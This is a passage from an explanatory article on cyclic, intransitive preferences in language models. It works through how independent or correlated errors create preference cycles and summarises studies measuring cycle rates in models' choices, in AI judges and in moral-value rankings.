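The formula has a more general consequence. Add up the policy's log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. The rewards contribute

[(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A))] / β = 0,

so the sum is the same for the best policy as for the reference model. In this example it is 3 · ln 2, or about 2.1, whatever the rewards are. For choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the sum is zero. A consistent scorer can break the majority cycle by reversing one of the three preferences, but under the KL penalty the best policy keeps the reference model's underlying inconsistency.

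### Independent errors

Occasional mistakes are enough to create cycles. Suppose a chooser has the order A, B, C but gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently of the other pairs. Its choices form a cycle in two cases:

- It gets only A and C the wrong way round, with probability e(1 − e)².
- It gets both A and B and B and C the wrong way round but A and C right, with probability e²(1 − e).

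If a chooser departs from a transitive scorer on each pair independently with probability e, the chance that a given triple is cyclic is e(1 − e), or 9% at e = 0.1. Ten options form 120 triples, so about 11 would be cyclic on average. The chance that all 45 pairwise choices fit a single order is only about 2.5%, so a chooser that agrees with the scorer on 90% of pairs will almost certainly make some cyclic choices.

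These figures depend on the errors being independent and equally likely for every pair. Correlated errors can make cycles rarer or more common. If the chooser misreads the instructions one time in ten and then reverses every choice in the set, each pair is wrong 10% of the time but no triple is cyclic. If each pair is still wrong 10% of the time, but the errors on A and B always coincide with those on B and C and never with those on A and C, the cycle rate is 20%.

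In practice, a chooser is more likely to confuse options that are close in value. If it independently gets each neighbouring pair wrong 10% of the time but never confuses A with C, the cycle rate falls to 1%.

### Cycles measured in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always took the first option would appear indifferent. Cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in random triples of outcomes became rarer as the models' scores on a general knowledge test rose, and occurred in less than 1% of triples for the largest models.

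*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found similar consistency in seven newer models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, and the models passed transitivity checks. High accuracy alone would not rule out cycles, because independent errors on the other 6% of choices would make about 5% of triples cyclic.

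Wang and colleagues gave models' choices consequences by making each model start work on the task it picked. When models chose between Quora questions, more capable models tended to have fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between cycle frequency and a general capability index. Removing the six models with the strongest position bias weakened this to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. On professional tasks, the correlation without strongly biased models was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 models.

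Wang and colleagues consider the figures for all 20 models more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict what a model will choose. But part of the trend may reflect weaker position bias in capable models rather than a more consistent ranking of the options.

Studies of language models as judges report higher rates of intransitivity. Xu and colleagues had two OpenAI models compare answers from three systems at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three systems were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips, and the order of the answers affected at least one of its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions.

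GPT-4-Turbo sometimes produced cycles even when swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts, so position bias was not the only cause. But when Xu and colleagues averaged its verdicts over all the instructions, they found no majority cycles among 20 systems. For judgments of long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

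*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides evidence for several competing orders. In the study, seven open-weight models compared jokes, city populations, isotope half-lives, and people in a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Even when the prompt wording and the order of options stayed fixed, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were more common than a single order with independent, identically distributed noise could explain.

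Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orders, which often predicted held-out choices better than a single order did. Mixtures also appeared in factual tasks. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, some of the fitted orders placed Denver third in population among 50 cities, while the most common order placed it 41st. For the newer Gemma 4 31B, one order was enough to describe the choices in the car dilemma, but the jokes required about three.

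Their test does not rule out other explanations. If some options are noisier than others, a model with one underlying order can violate the strong condition but satisfy the weak one. Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model allows for this. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several orders from correlated noise.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, removed sampling noise by reading the probabilities of the two labels directly. They turned reasoning off in five models and gave them pairs of violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness. They tested each model at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 pairs across the five models.

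In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single order. Coin flips would do so in about one set in 400, so the choices had a lot of structure. But only 8 sets fitted an order with every choice at 90% probability or more, and 13 fitted a mixture of orders. A set's majority choices can fit a single order even when its choice probabilities fit no mixture of orders. For example, if A always beats B and B always beats C, every order in the mixture must put A above C, so no mixture can produce a 50% result for A against C.

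Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or whether a transitive ranking existed, in 26 of 30 cases. But averaging each model's 12 sets produced a transitive ranking for four of the five models, and for three of those four, it matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can therefore hide cycles as well as create them, so the low rates of cycles in studies that pool prompts or presentation orders may not apply to a single conversation.

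### Whether capable models become transitive anyway

Capable models might still become transitive, even though a transitive scorer does not guarantee it. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence for a mechanism. They could predict an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity while it processed a description of that outcome alone, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. If a network computes one value for each option and compares those values on every menu, it nearly meets the conditions of the proof.

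Training may also discourage cyclic preferences if it includes tasks where they cause losses that reduce the reward. Wasson and colleagues mention the money pump, a classic argument in which an agent with cyclic preferences accepts a series of trades that each look worthwhile and ends up with the goods it started with but less money.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether consistency extends to new sets of options. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models put two versions of the same statement in the right order 97% of the time. The researchers then had the models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers A to B should prefer an improved version of A to B at least as often.

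On average across 16 model configurations, the chance of choosing a version rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5% of cases. The figure was lower for GPT-5.4 than for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, both without reasoning (41% against 54%) and with it (59% against 74%). Reasoning raised the figure for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered it for GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 71%.

This is a much stricter test than counting cycles. A fall from 95% to 90% counts as a failure, even though the model still prefers both versions to the unrelated statement and its majority choices contain no cycle. The results therefore do not contradict the low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found, but they weaken the claim that consistency grows steadily with scale.

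Even if the most capable models showed no cycles, the reward model's transitive scores would not explain why. Training with the same reward model can produce a policy whose choices cycle or one whose choices do not, depending on the reference model, the menus in the training data and how the network generalises. GLM-4.5's base model passed Ajayi and colleagues' test in 10% of cases, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning, so later training may improve consistency. However, the researchers measured the base model differently, and later training involves much more than a reward model. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model with different scorers, some consistent across menus and some not, and count the cycles in each copy's choices on new menus.
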